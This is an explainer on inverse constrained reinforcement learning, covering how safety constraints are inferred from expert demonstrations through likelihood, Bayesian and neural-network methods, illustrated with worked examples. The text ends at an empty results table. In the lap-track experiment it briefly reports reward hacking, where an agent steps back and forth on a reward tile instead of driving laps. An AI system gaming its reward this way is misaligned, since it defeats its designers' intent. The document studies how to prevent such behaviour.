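# Inverse constrained reinforcement learning: inferring safety constraints from demonstrations

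## The problem: what is inferred, and from what

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a family of methods that infer which states or actions a competent demonstrator was avoiding. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. An ICRL method takes examples of the demonstrator's behaviour and a statement of the goal, and returns a constraint, which is a rule about what must not happen on the way to that goal.

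Engineers want such methods because the goal of a task is usually far easier to write down than everything a sensible person would avoid doing while pursuing it. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a designer who rewards a driving agent for short journey times. A human driver with the same instruction would still obey the traffic rules and avoid endangering passers-by, but the agent is given only the reward.

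A cartoon of the problem shows two bridges. The lower bridge is on the shorter route to the goal, but a lion on it attacks anyone who tries to cross. The agent trains in a simulator that has both bridges but no lion, so it learns to maximise its reward by taking the lower bridge, and in the real world the lion eats it. The expert knows about the lion and takes the longer route over the upper bridge. An observer who knows that the expert wants to arrive quickly can infer that the lower bridge should be avoided, without knowing why.

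The general inference is that if a competent expert passed up a rewarding option, that option was probably forbidden. In the strict version, which Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) state in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the expert is perfectly optimal, so any action that would earn more than the expert's own must violate the constraint. Otherwise the expert would have taken it. Options that would have earned less are uninformative. For example, the expert would ignore a third bridge, further off than the other two, whether or not it was safe.

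The same reasoning appeared slightly earlier in control and robotics. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) assumed that the cost function and equations of motion were known. They treated every feasible trajectory with a lower cost than a safe, optimal demonstration as unsafe, then searched for a set of forbidden regions consistent with both the safe and the unsafe trajectories.

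### The vocabulary, on the two bridges

Researchers describe the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $r(s,a)$. In the bridge example, the states are the agent's possible positions, the actions are steps in each direction, and the reward is higher the sooner the agent arrives. Most versions add a time limit and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

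A trajectory $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions in one run through the environment, such as one walk from start to goal. Its total reward is $r(\tau)$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Always heading for the lower bridge is a policy, and so is tossing a coin where the paths divide. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

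Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a budget $\alpha$, and looks for the best policy that stays within the budget:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[r(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[c(\tau)] \le \alpha .$$

Suppose crossing the lower bridge has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0. With $\alpha = 0$ the agent must never cross it, so the constraint is hard. With $\alpha = 0.05$ the constraint is soft. Ignoring discounting, a policy may send the agent over the lower bridge in up to one run in twenty, because the limit applies to the average cost across runs and not to each run. Under a hard constraint the size of the cost doesn't matter, so the constraint reduces to a set $C$ of state-action pairs that must never occur. Most of the early work concerns hard constraints.

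Such a set can contain both rules and physical limits. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a generic model of a car with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². For a particular car on a particular road, a speed limit rules out everything above 100 km/h and the engine rules out accelerations above 4 m/s². Both limits belong in $C$. We can't tell from behaviour alone whether a limit comes from the law or the car, and the distinction doesn't matter for predicting what the driver will do.

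Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an older method related to ICRL, infers a reward function from demonstrations, which are trajectories the expert produced. In the bridges example, IRL would have to infer the expert's reason for walking from scratch.

### The task and its inputs

An ICRL method takes a set $\mathcal{D}$ of demonstrations, a nominal reward and a nominal environment. The nominal reward is the stated goal and the nominal environment is the simulator, both before any inferred constraint is added, so the nominal environment here has no lion. The method outputs a cost function, or a set $C$ for hard constraints. Anwar and colleagues define success as recovering a cost function that, when added to the nominal MDP, makes the optimal policy generate the same trajectories as those in $\mathcal{D}$.

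The environment can be provided as a full model, with every transition probability specified, or as a simulator that the method can only run. According to Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, methods from control theory typically need the equations of motion in closed form, while ICRL usually needs only a simulator. However, ICRL then requires a great deal of trial and error, during which the agent may break the constraint it is supposed to be learning. This could be dangerous on a physical robot, whereas in a simulator it only uses computing time.

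Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, and that ICRL narrows them down by assuming the reward is known. For example, an expert who takes the upper bridge might be avoiding the lower one or might enjoy the view from the upper one, and the walk looks the same either way. The assumption is reasonable for a goal like getting there fast, but less so when people weigh comfort, habit and effort in ways that nobody has written down.

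### What the demonstrator has to be like

The expert must know about the constraint, obey it, and otherwise pursue the reward about as well as possible. If the expert doesn't know about the constraint or doesn't obey it, the learner can miss it, whereas if the expert pursues the reward poorly, the learner can infer a constraint that doesn't exist.

If an expert who has never heard of the lion crosses the lower bridge while the lion sleeps, the demonstration indicates that the bridge is allowed. In Scobee and Sastry's formulation, one such crossing is enough to keep the method from learning that the bridge is off limits, even if every other demonstration goes the long way round. The method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and otherwise the result may be too permissive. They suggest relaxing this requirement in future work, since real recordings are not always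 labeled as successes or failures.

Inefficiency has the reverse effect. An expert who takes the upper bridge out of habit makes the lower one look forbidden. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022), which studies limits that hold only on average, hypothesizes that its method would respond to suboptimal demonstrations by learning alternative constraints that make them optimal. The paper did not measure this, but it follows from the way the problem is set up. Chou and colleagues partly protect against this error by allowing for some inefficiency. If the expert's route may be up to 10% longer than necessary, and the expert walked 110 metres, then only routes shorter than 100 metres count as evidence of a prohibition. A larger allowance leaves fewer routes that count as evidence, so less can be learned about the constraints.

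Another assumption is that all the demonstrations come from one type of expert. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) lists this, together with the fully known reward, as a restriction of existing work. A courier and a tourist may both avoid the lion but choose the rest of their routes for quite different reasons.

### The maximum entropy model

Real experts are not perfect optimisers, so most ICRL methods borrow a model of noisy choice from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It assigns each trajectory a probability that grows exponentially with its reward. In the form that ICRL uses,

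$$P(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{\beta r(\tau)}\, \mathbb{1}(\tau),$$

where $\mathbb{1}(\tau)$ is 1 if the trajectory is feasible and 0 if it is not, and $Z$ is the sum of $e^{\beta r(\tau)}$ over all feasible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely. A constraint enters through $\mathbb{1}(\tau)$: forbidding the lower bridge sets the probability of every walk across it to zero and shares that probability out among the walks that remain.

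The parameter $\beta$ measures how rational the demonstrator is. At $\beta = 0$ the reward has no influence and behaviour is random. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the demonstrator becomes a perfect optimiser. Suppose there are only two routes, one over the lower bridge that earns 10 and one over the upper bridge that earns 9. With $\beta = 1$, an unconstrained walker takes the lower bridge 73% of the time and the upper bridge 27% of the time, so one walk over the upper bridge is only weak evidence that the lower bridge is forbidden. Ten independent walks, all over the upper bridge, would have a probability of about two in a million if both bridges were open, and a probability of 1 if the lower bridge were forbidden. With $\beta = 5$, even one walk over the upper bridge is strong evidence, because an unconstrained walker would take that route less than 1% of the time.

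Scobee and Sastry leave $\beta$ out of their notation and assume that the scale of the reward already accounts for it. The choice of scale therefore affects the inference. Rewards of 100 and 90 describe the same preference as 10 and 9, but they imply a much more reliable walker, so the same data support a firmer conclusion.

To test how well the model describes people, Ziebart and colleagues fitted it to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They learned the drivers' shared preferences from a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the rest. The most likely route under the model matched at least 90% of the distance actually driven on 53% of the test trips, compared with 43% for a model based on expected travel times. Nearly half the trips still departed noectiably from the prediction, presumably few of them because of a prohibition.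 The formula is also exact only when every action has a single certain outcome; otherwise it is an approximation.

### A constraint is not a large penalty

A penalty subtracted from the reward for crossing the lower bridge could explain the expert's detour without any constraint. Liu and colleagues use a small example to show why the two explanations differ. Again one path earns 10 but passes through a state that the expert avoids, and the expert takes the other path, which earns 9. A penalty of 1.5 would reduce the first path's reward to 8.5, making the second path the higher-earning one, so the demonstrations fit either this penalty or a prohibition on the state.

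| | First path, no correction | First path, with penalty of 1.5 | Second path | Choice under penalty | Choice under prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 10 | 8.5 | 9 | second path | second path |
| New environment | 10 | 8.5 | 8 | first path | second path |

In the new environment, the second path has a lower reward, perhaps because the upper bridge now has a queue. The penalty no longer outweighs the difference in reward between the two paths, so the agent walks into the lion.

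A larger penalty would have worked, but if the expert always takes the best available path, the demonstrations show only that the penalty exceeds 1. They give no basis for choosing between 1.5 and 1,000. A hard constraint avoids this choice by assuming that no reward is ever enough to justify a violation. That assumption is right for a danger such as a lion, but not for a toll, which is worth paying when the reward is large enough.

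Yue and colleagues compared learned penalties with learned constraints in four small gridworlds, which are mazes of square cells. They learned both in one version of each maze and reused them in a version with a higher reward at the goal and more random movement. The penalties led to policies that entered forbidden cells, while the constraints brought violations down to zero. However, the penalties took fewer samples to learn in the original mazes. The safety guarantee for constraints holds only for places that are off limits in both environments, and only for hard constraints, because new circumstances can make it worthwhile to violate a soft one.

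### Many constraints fit the same behaviour

Even when the reward is fixed, more than one constraint can fit the demonstrations. Forbidding everything that the expert did not do always fits, and it also maximises the probability of the demonstrations under the maximum entropy model. For example, suppose that a third route, over a distant bridge, is added to the two and has a reward of 5, with $\beta = 1$ as before. With nothing forbidden, a walk over the upper bridge has a probability of 27%. Forbidding the lower bridge raises that to 98%. Forbidding the distant bridge as well raises it to 100%, even though that bridge is harmless. Scobee and Sastry note that if every combination of state-action pairs is a candidate, the best-scoring constraint is always the most restrictive one that is consistent with the demonstrations.

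ICRL methods therefore need some preference for small constraints, whether they add prohibitions one at a time and stop early or train a neural network with a penalty for each thing it forbids. Judging by the numbers above, this can work because the prohibition that matters improves the fit enormously, while the superfluous one barely improves it.

Even with a preference for small constraints, demonstrations may not reveal exactly which states are forbidden. The expert's detour shows that something on the lower route is forbidden, but not which plank of the bridge the lion is on. Chou and colleagues counted the possibilities in a grid of 5 by 5 cells with a U-shaped forbidden region, where the expert takes the shortest safe path. Before any demonstration there are $2^{25}$ possible forbidden sets, about 34 million. Four demonstrations reduce this to 256 if they are used only as proof that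 the cells they visit are safe. Adding the inference that every shorter path must be unsafe leaves 3. These three sets differ only in the status of two cells, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not distinguish the sets, because no choice of start and goal gives a shorter path through just one of those cells.

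## Inferring constraints in a small, known environment

Several forbidden sets can fit the same demonstrations. Chou and colleagues could narrow down the possibilities but had no principled way to tell which was most likely. Scobee and Sastry rank constraints by how probable each one makes the demonstrations. Their method requires an environment small enough to list every state and action, with known transitions and reward.

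In *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee (2020) gives a practical reason for learning from successful demonstrations, which can reveal a person's safety limits without a near miss. An alternative is for the person to watch a robot and step in when it seems unsafe, but this reveals their limits only when things are already going badly.

### Ranking constraints by likelihood

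If the $N$ demonstrations are independent, the maximum entropy model gives their joint probability under a constraint set $C$ as

$$P(\mathcal{D}\mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{\tau\in\mathcal{D}} e^{r(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}^C(\tau), \qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\tau} e^{r(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}^C(\tau),$$

where $\mathbb{1}^C(\tau)$ is the feasibility indicator with $C$ in force. If no constraint set is more plausible than another beforehand, the set that maximises this likelihood is also the most probable one given the demonstrations.

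A set $C$ that rules out even one demonstration puts a zero into the product, so its likelihood is zero. For every other $C$ the product is the same, because the reward and the demonstrations don't change. Only $Z(C)$ varies, and a smaller $Z(C)$ gives a higher likelihood. Let $q$ be the probability that an unconstrained demonstrator would produce a trajectory that $C$ rules out. Then $Z(C)$ is $(1-q)$ times its unconstrained value, and

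$$P(\mathcal{D}\mid C) = \frac{P(\mathcal{D}\mid \emptyset)}{(1-q)^N}.$$

Among the constraints that the real demonstrators never violated, the best is the one that an unconstrained demonstrator would be most likely to violate.

### Choosing one constraint at a time

Scobee and Sastry build $C$ from three kinds of simple constraint. A state constraint forbids one state, such as a single cell of a grid. An action constraint forbids one action everywhere, such as moving diagonally. A feature constraint forbids everything with a certain property, such as stepping on wet ground. Forbidding a state also forbids any action certain to lead there and any state left with no permitted action.

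Even a grid of 9 by 9 cells with eight directions of movement and two features has 91 simple constraints and more than $10^{27}$ combinations of them. Scobee and Sastry avoid searching the combinations by adding one constraint at a time:

1. Compute how a maximum entropy demonstrator would behave under the constraints found so far.
2. Follow that behaviour forward in time to find the proportion of trajectories that include each state, action and feature at least once.
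3. Discard every candidate that appears in a demonstration.
4. Forbid the remaining candidate with the largest proportion, provided that this improves the fit enough, and return to step 1.

Step 2 specifies "at least once" because forbidding a cell removes a walk only once, however many times the walk visits that cell. The standard algorithm from inverse reinforcement learning counts every visit, so a walker who stayed in a cell for ten steps would count ten times.

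This greedy procedure may miss the best combination. The busiest cell may lie mostly on trajectories that two other cells would have covered between them. Choosing the best combination is a version of the maximum coverage problem, for which nobody knows an efficient exact method, but the greedy choice comes with a guarantee. After $i$ constraints, it has removed at least

$$1-\left(\frac{i-1}{i}\right)^i$$

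of the probability that the best possible set of $i$ constraints would remove. This fraction is 1 for a single constraint, 0.75 for two and 0.70 for three, and it falls towards 0.63 as the number grows. The guarantee concerns the amount of probability removed, and does not ensure that the chosen constraints are the true ones.

The procedure also needs a reason to stop, because forbidding one more unvisited state never makes the fit worse. Scobee and Sastry measure the fit by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

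$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathcal{D}}\,\|\,P_C)=\sum_{\tau} P_{\mathcal{D}}(\tau)\,\ln\frac{P_{\mathcal{D}}(\tau)}{P_C(\tau)} .$$

Here $P_{\mathcal{D}}(\tau)$ is the share of demonstrations that follow trajectory $\tau$, and $P_C(\tau)$ is its probability under the model. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows when the model gives a low probability to trajectories that demonstrators often followed. Unlike the likelihood, it doesn't shrink just because there are more demonstrations.

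The procedure stops when the next constraint would reduce the divergence by no more than a chosen threshold, however large the remaining divergence is. From the formulas above, the reduction equals $-\ln(1-q)$, with $q$ now measured under the constraints already in place. With a threshold of 0.1, a new constraint must therefore rule out trajectories whose total probability under the current model is at least 9.5%.

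### Four routes, worked through

Suppose four routes lead to a goal, each through a different state, with rewards of −2, −3, −4 and −8. Every demonstration takes the third route. The table gives the probability of each route as the procedure adds constraints.

| Forbidden so far | Route 1 (−2) | Route 2 (−3) | Route 3 (−4) | Route 4 (−8) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.664 | 0.244 | 0.090 | 0.002 | 2.41 |
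| Route 1 | 0 | 0.727 | 0.268 | 0.005 | 1.32 |
| Routes 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

At first the model gives the third route a probability of $e^{-4}/(e^{-2}+e^{-3}+e^{-4}+e^{-8}) = 0.090$. The first route is the most probable one that nobody took, so the procedure forbids its state. This raises the third route's probability to 0.268 and lowers the divergence by 1.09. Forbidding the second route raises the third route's probability to 0.982 and lowers the divergence by another 1.30. Forbidding the fourth would lower the divergence by only 0.018, to zero. That reduction is below the threshold of 0.1, so the procedure stops without forbidding the fourth route.

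The fourth route might also have a lion, but the method can't detect constraints on options this unattractive. If a robot later had a reason to take that route, it would get no warning.

The first two prohibitions are also less certain than they appear from the numbers. If the demonstrators simply preferred the third route by the equivalent of 6.3 in extra reward, they would take it with probability 0.982 even if nothing were forbidden. The method would still infer the same two constraints, because it assumes the stated reward is complete.

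### A simulated grid and sixteen volunteers

Scobee and Sastry first tested the method on a simulated 9 by 9 grid. The agent had to take as short a path as possible from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. Some cells produced a "green" or "blue" feature, and the true environment had feature, action and state constraints. From 100 demonstrations, with a threshold of 0.1, the method inferred constraints of all three kinds that agreed with the true ones. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading right would almost never make that move even if it were allowed, so the ban could not be detected from the demonstrations.

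They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging ten independent draws for each setting. Lowering the threshold produced more false positives (inferred constraints that did not exist), while adding demonstrations produced fewer. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model could match the data closely and still contain many false constraints. The number of demonstrations matters because a cell that one unconstrained walker in ten would cross has a 35% chance of being absent from ten demonstrations, but only about a 0.003% chance with a hundred.

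This test favoured the method because the simulated agents behaved exactly as the maximum entropy model assumes. For a harder test, Scobee and Sastry used recordings of 16 volunteers walking across a room around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into cells one foot square and allowed only state constraints. They obtained the nominal reward by applying maximum entropy IRL to recordings of people walking to the same goal without the obstacle, rather than writing it by hand.

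The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the room. It didn't mark every cell of the obstacle, but the cells it did mark made the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three cells where there was no obstacle. A lower threshold would have marked more of the obstacle at the risk of more such errors.

Learning the reward from the empty room partly addresses the concern about unstated preferences. If people tend to drift to one side when they walk, the learned reward can include that habit, and the method then identifies only what changed when the obstacle was added. But this requires recordings from before the constraint existed, which are rarely available. For example, it is impossible to record how today's drivers would behave on a road that had never had traffic laws.

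Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that the method relies on deterministic transitions and on demonstrations free of violations. Even rare violations can badly distort the result. In the four-route example, suppose 1% of demonstrators take the forbidden first route and the rest take the third. The method can no longer forbid the first route, so it forbids the second and stops. In the resulting model, 88% of walkers take the first route, although only 1% of demonstrators did.

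### When actions have uncertain outcomes

The maximum entropy model, as used so far, handles random transitions poorly because it treats chance outcomes as if the driver could choose them. Suppose a driver can take a paved road that earns 5 or a gravel shortcut that earns 10 with a probability of 1% and −10 otherwise. The shortcut earns −9.8 on average, so a sensible driver avoids it. The usual approximation multiplies the exponential of each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability. Since $0.01 \times e^{10}$ is greater than $e^5$, the approximation predicts that drivers take the gravel about 60% of the time. After several drivers stayed on the paved road, the method would infer that the gravel was forbidden.

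McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, solved this with maximum causal entropy, a version of the model in which each choice depends only on what the demonstrator could know at the time. It works backwards from the end of the task:

$$Q_t(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V_{t+1}(s')\big],\qquad V_t(s)=\ln\sum_{a\ \text{allowed}}e^{Q_t(s,a)},\qquad \pi_t(a\mid s)=e^{Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s)} .$$

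$Q_t(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$, averaged over the possible next states $s'$. $V_t(s)$ combines the values of all the permitted actions, giving most weight to the best. Because the averaging over outcomes now comes before the exponential, the gravel road has a value of −9.8, and under the model a driver would take it less than once in a million trips.

Randomness also complicates the definition of a constraint. If every step near a cliff carries some risk of slipping off, a rule that allows no risk may leave no permitted path. McPherson and colleagues therefore use chance constraints, which permit an action only if its probability of leading into a forbidden state $x$ is at most a limit $\psi(x)$. The limit ranges from 0, which allows no risk, to 1, which has no effect.

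The method can estimate the limit from the data by using, for each candidate state, the lowest limit consistent with the demonstrations. This is normally the largest risk of entering that state that a demonstrator accepted. A lower limit would rule out a demonstration, and a higher one would remove less probability. The limit applies to the risk of the action the expert chose, not to where the action led, so an unlucky slip doesn't count as a violation. Scobee and Sastry had suggested a different treatment in an appendix, which assumes that runs ending in such slips are never included in the data.

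McPherson and colleagues compute the scores of all candidate constraints in the same backward pass that computes the values, so handling randomness doesn't increase the order of the method's computational complexity. They tested the method on 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random wrong direction. They fixed $\psi$ at 0.25 for every state, which ruled out stepping deliberately into a forbidden cell but allowed walking past one. The test therefore didn't show how accurately the method can recover an expert's tolerance for risk.

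McPherson (2022) reports in *Towards Mutual Understanding between Mortals and Machines in Motion for Safety* that the method first marked a cell on the straight line from start to goal, which an unconstrained agent would have avoided only 29% of the time. The gains became much smaller after the fourth constraint. The fifth was still correct, but the sixth was false and lay just beyond the area that the demonstrations covered. Under the model at that point, 96% of behaviour would already have avoided this cell, so a stopping threshold of 0.1 would have rejected it. Three true constraints in the upper half of the grid remained undetected because the task gave agents little reason to go there, though demonstrations of other tasks might reveal them.

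The causal model still assumes that experts weigh risks by their average outcome, so a driver who greatly overestimates the danger of gravel would seem to be obeying a rule against driving on it. McPherson and colleagues suggest that a model of how people judge risk might fit human experts better.

### A probability for each constraint

All of these methods return a single set of constraints, with no measure of confidence in it. In the four-route example, the output is the same whether the fourth route is known to be safe or merely untested. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) replaced the single set with a posterior distribution, which is the probability of each possible constraint set given the demonstrations.

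The four routes show what this adds. Assume that every constraint set that leaves the third route open is equally likely beforehand, so that each of the other routes starts with a 50% chance of being forbidden. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

| Demonstrations, all on route 3 | Route 1 forbidden | Route 2 forbidden | Route 4 forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 76% | 50% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 55% |
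| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |

Ten demonstrations are enough to leave almost no doubt about the first two routes, but they provide almost no information about the fourth. The fourth becomes suspect only after a hundred demonstrations, because by then one or two unconstrained walkers would probably have taken it. The greedy method doesn't account for this slow accumulation of evidence because its stopping rule doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations.

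A real grid has far too many constraint sets to list, so the algorithm samples them. As Liu and colleagues describe it, each sample is a candidate set of forbidden states and a penalty for entering them. The algorithm computes how a causal entropy demonstrator would behave under that candidate, then how probable that behavior makes the real demonstrations. Candidates that make the demonstrations more probable appear more often among the samples. A user can take the most probable set or average the samples to get each state's probability of being forbidden.

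Papadimitriou and colleagues report that their method infers constraints more accurately and produces safer policies than earlier methods. It also works with suboptimal demonstrations and with fragments of trajectories, even isolated state-action pairs. An engineer can use the probabilities to request new demonstrations where the uncertainty is greatest, or to have a robot avoid any state that has a substantial chance of being forbidden.

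Inference takes a lot of computation because each new candidate constraint means working out the demonstrator's behaviour again. Papadimitriou and colleagues reduce this computation with a hierarchical version that infers constraints separately in different parts of the environment and then combines them. It still needs a finite list of states, which a robot arm or a car doesn't have because its position and speed vary continuously.

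## Learning constraints with neural networks

To handle continuous states, Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of forbidden states with a neural network. Their feasibility classifier $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, takes any state-action pair and outputs a number near 1 if it classifies the pair as allowed and near 0 if forbidden. The method needs a simulator for training, but not the transition probabilities.

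### The training loop

Training alternates between a policy and the classifier:

1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint.
2. Run the policy in the simulator and record its trajectories.
3. Raise the classifier's output where the expert goes more often than the policy, and lower it where the policy goes more often than the expert.
4. Return to step 1.

Step 3 follows from the same likelihood that the greedy method maximises. Anwar and colleagues replace the feasibility indicator with $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$, the product of the classifier's outputs along a trajectory. The likelihood still contains the sum $Z$, which nobody can compute for a robot. But the gradient of $\ln Z$ is an average over the trajectories of a maximum entropy demonstrator who obeys the current constraint, and a sample of the policy's own runs can estimate that average. With $N$ demonstrations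 $\tau_i$ and $M$ policy trajectories $\hat\tau_j$, the gradient of the log-likelihood per demonstration is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta \ln \zeta_\theta(\tau_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\nabla_\theta \ln \zeta_\theta(\hat\tau_j).$$

Suppose the classifier had a separate parameter for each state-action pair, passed through a sigmoid, the S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the expert visits a pair $e$ times per trajectory on average and the policy visits it $p$ times, the gradient for that pair is

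$$(e-p)(1-\zeta).$$

In the two-bridge example, both outputs start at 0.5. The expert always uses the upper bridge, while the policy under the untrained constraint uses the lower one 73% of the time. The gradient is $(0-0.73)\times 0.5=-0.365$ for the lower bridge and $+0.365$ for the upper bridge. The next policy uses the lower bridge less, so the gradients shrink. They reach zero when the policy uses each bridge as often as the expert does.

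A third bridge that neither the expert nor the policy visits has a gradient of zero and keeps its starting value. In a real network, all state-action pairs share the same parameters, so the output for an unvisited bridge depends on how the network generalises from places that the expert or the policy did visit.

### Keeping the constraint small and the training stable

Anwar and colleagues subtract a penalty of $\delta\,|1-\zeta_\theta(\tau)|$ for each trajectory to keep the classifier from forbidding everything the expert happened not to do. The penalty pushes the outputs back towards 1, and they set $\delta$ to 0.5 or 0.6. In the one-parameter version, suppose that each trajectory visits a pair at most once, everything else on the trajectory is allowed, and the penalty is averaged over trajectories. A weight of 0.5 then protects an almost fully allowed pair until the policy visits it more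 than three times as often as the expert, but never protects a pair that only the policy visits.

For step 1, the policy solves

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[r(\tau)]+\frac{1}{\beta}\mathcal{H}(\pi)-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[1-\zeta_\theta(\tau)]-\alpha\big).$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ weights the penalty for breaking the constraint. It rises while the policy's average cost exceeds the budget $\alpha$ and falls when the cost is below it. The constraint is meant to be hard, but a sigmoid never outputs exactly 1, so every trajectory has some cost and the method in principle needs a small positive budget. The cost also grows quickly with the length of the run. If the classifier gives every step of a 1,000-step run a feasibility of 0.999, the product is only 0.37 and the cost is 0.63.

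The entropy $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ measures how random the policy is, and including it makes the trained policy match the maximum entropy model. However, the published settings give it a weight of zero in every experiment. The tested policies were therefore trained to be perfect optimisers, and their training corresponds less closely to the likelihood than it does in the derivation.

Training a new policy is by far the slowest step, so the method updates the classifier up to ten times for each policy. With these updates, the old trajectories become less representative of what a policy would do under the new constraint. Importance weights correct for this by multiplying each visit by the ratio of the new feasibility to the old one. If the classifier has lowered the feasibility of a state-action pair from 0.8 to 0.4, each recorded visit to that pair counts half. The correction becomes unreliable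 after large changes, so the method stops updating early once an estimate of the KL divergence between the old and new policies passes a threshold. Anwar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated running robot without the weights, without early stopping and without either, and found that each was important to the method's success.

### A lap track and two robots

The method was first tested on a track on an 11 by 11 grid, where the agent earned a reward of 3 each time it moved onto a tile marked with a dollar. The designers wanted it to drive clockwise round the track. An unconstrained agent instead stepped back and forth on one dollar tile and earned more than the expert driving laps. This is reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way its designers did not intend. From one 200-step demonstration, the method learned a constraint that made the agent drive round the track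 as intended.

The other two tests used HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with 18 state dimensions, and Ant, a four-legged robot with 113. Anwar and colleagues rewarded both for distance in any direction. Moving backwards was easier, so they forbade every state with $x<-3$, in effect putting a wall behind each robot. They gave the method 10 demonstrations for HalfCheetah and 45 for Ant.

They compared the full method with two simpler ones. The first trained a binary classifier to distinguish expert trajectories from the agent's, then used it as the constraint. The second adapted generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a policy learns to fool a network that tries to tell it apart from the expert. This version added $\ln\zeta(s,a)$ to the known reward instead of training the policy under a separate constraint. The GAIL version and the full method both matched the expert's performance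 in all three environments, while the binary classifier did much worse.

The difference between the full method and the GAIL version appeared when Anwar and colleagues reused the Ant constraints on two new agents, an Ant with two of its legs disabled and a point robot with a different goal, moving anticlockwise in a circle of radius 10. Only the full method's constraint let the new agents reach expert-level reward. The baselines' constraints apparently forbade far too much, since agents under either one never crossed the wall but earned even less than an unconstrained agent, whose episodes ended as soon as it crossed.

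Comparing the gradients suggests why. In the one-parameter version, the usual training rule for a binary classifier gives $e(1-\zeta)-p\zeta$. If the expert and the policy visit a pair equally often, this rule pulls its feasibility towards 0.5, so even harmless pairs end up half forbidden, whereas the likelihood gradient for such pairs is zero.

Most of Ant's 113 state dimensions don't apply to a point robot, so for the point-robot transfer Anwar and colleagues trained a new constraint on Ant's $x$ and $y$ coordinates alone. This choice specified in advance that the constraint concerned position. The experiment therefore shows that a position constraint can transfer between robots, but not that the method can identify which of the 113 inputs a constraint depends on.

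### Limits that hold on average

*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* adapts the loop to limits such as "on average, use no more than 3 units of energy". A classifier that labels single steps as allowed or forbidden can't represent such a limit.

The method keeps a set $\Pi$ of all the policies it has trained so far. After adding the best policy under the current cost function, it chooses a new cost function by solving

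$$\max_c\;\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c(\tau)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c(\tau)]\le\alpha,$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. This raises the cost of whichever policy in the set is currently cheapest, while the expert stays within the budget. Eventually every policy except the expert's costs too much. If only one policy achieves the expert's reward, the procedure provably ends with a policy that produces the same trajectories.

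The practical version replaces the lowest-cost policy with a weighted mixture of all the policies, which is easier to compute but loses the guarantee. It also gives less weight to trajectories that resemble the expert's. Otherwise, training would raise the cost of these trajectories when they appear in the agent's data and lower it when they appear in the expert's, which would slow learning.

### A shared benchmark

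Early studies each used their own environments and demonstrations, so their results were hard to compare. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a common set of tests with five simulated robots and two highway-driving tasks. The driving tasks use drone recordings of German highways, divided into 3,041 scenarios. The agent controls one car while the others follow their recorded paths. In one task it must stay below 40 m/s (144 km/h), and in the other it must keep at least 20 metres from other vehicles.

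Liu and colleagues trained agents that knew the speed or distance limit, and used their trajectories as the expert demonstrations. They did not use the recorded human drivers as experts because nobody knows the exact rules those drivers followed, so the inferred constraints could not have been checked against the true ones.

They also introduced variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning (VICRL), which learns a probability distribution over each state-action pair's feasibility instead of a single value. This brings the Bayesian idea to continuous environments. The table gives the percentage of test runs in which each method's policy broke the true constraint.

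| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Pendulum | Walker | Swimmer | Highway speed | Highway distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
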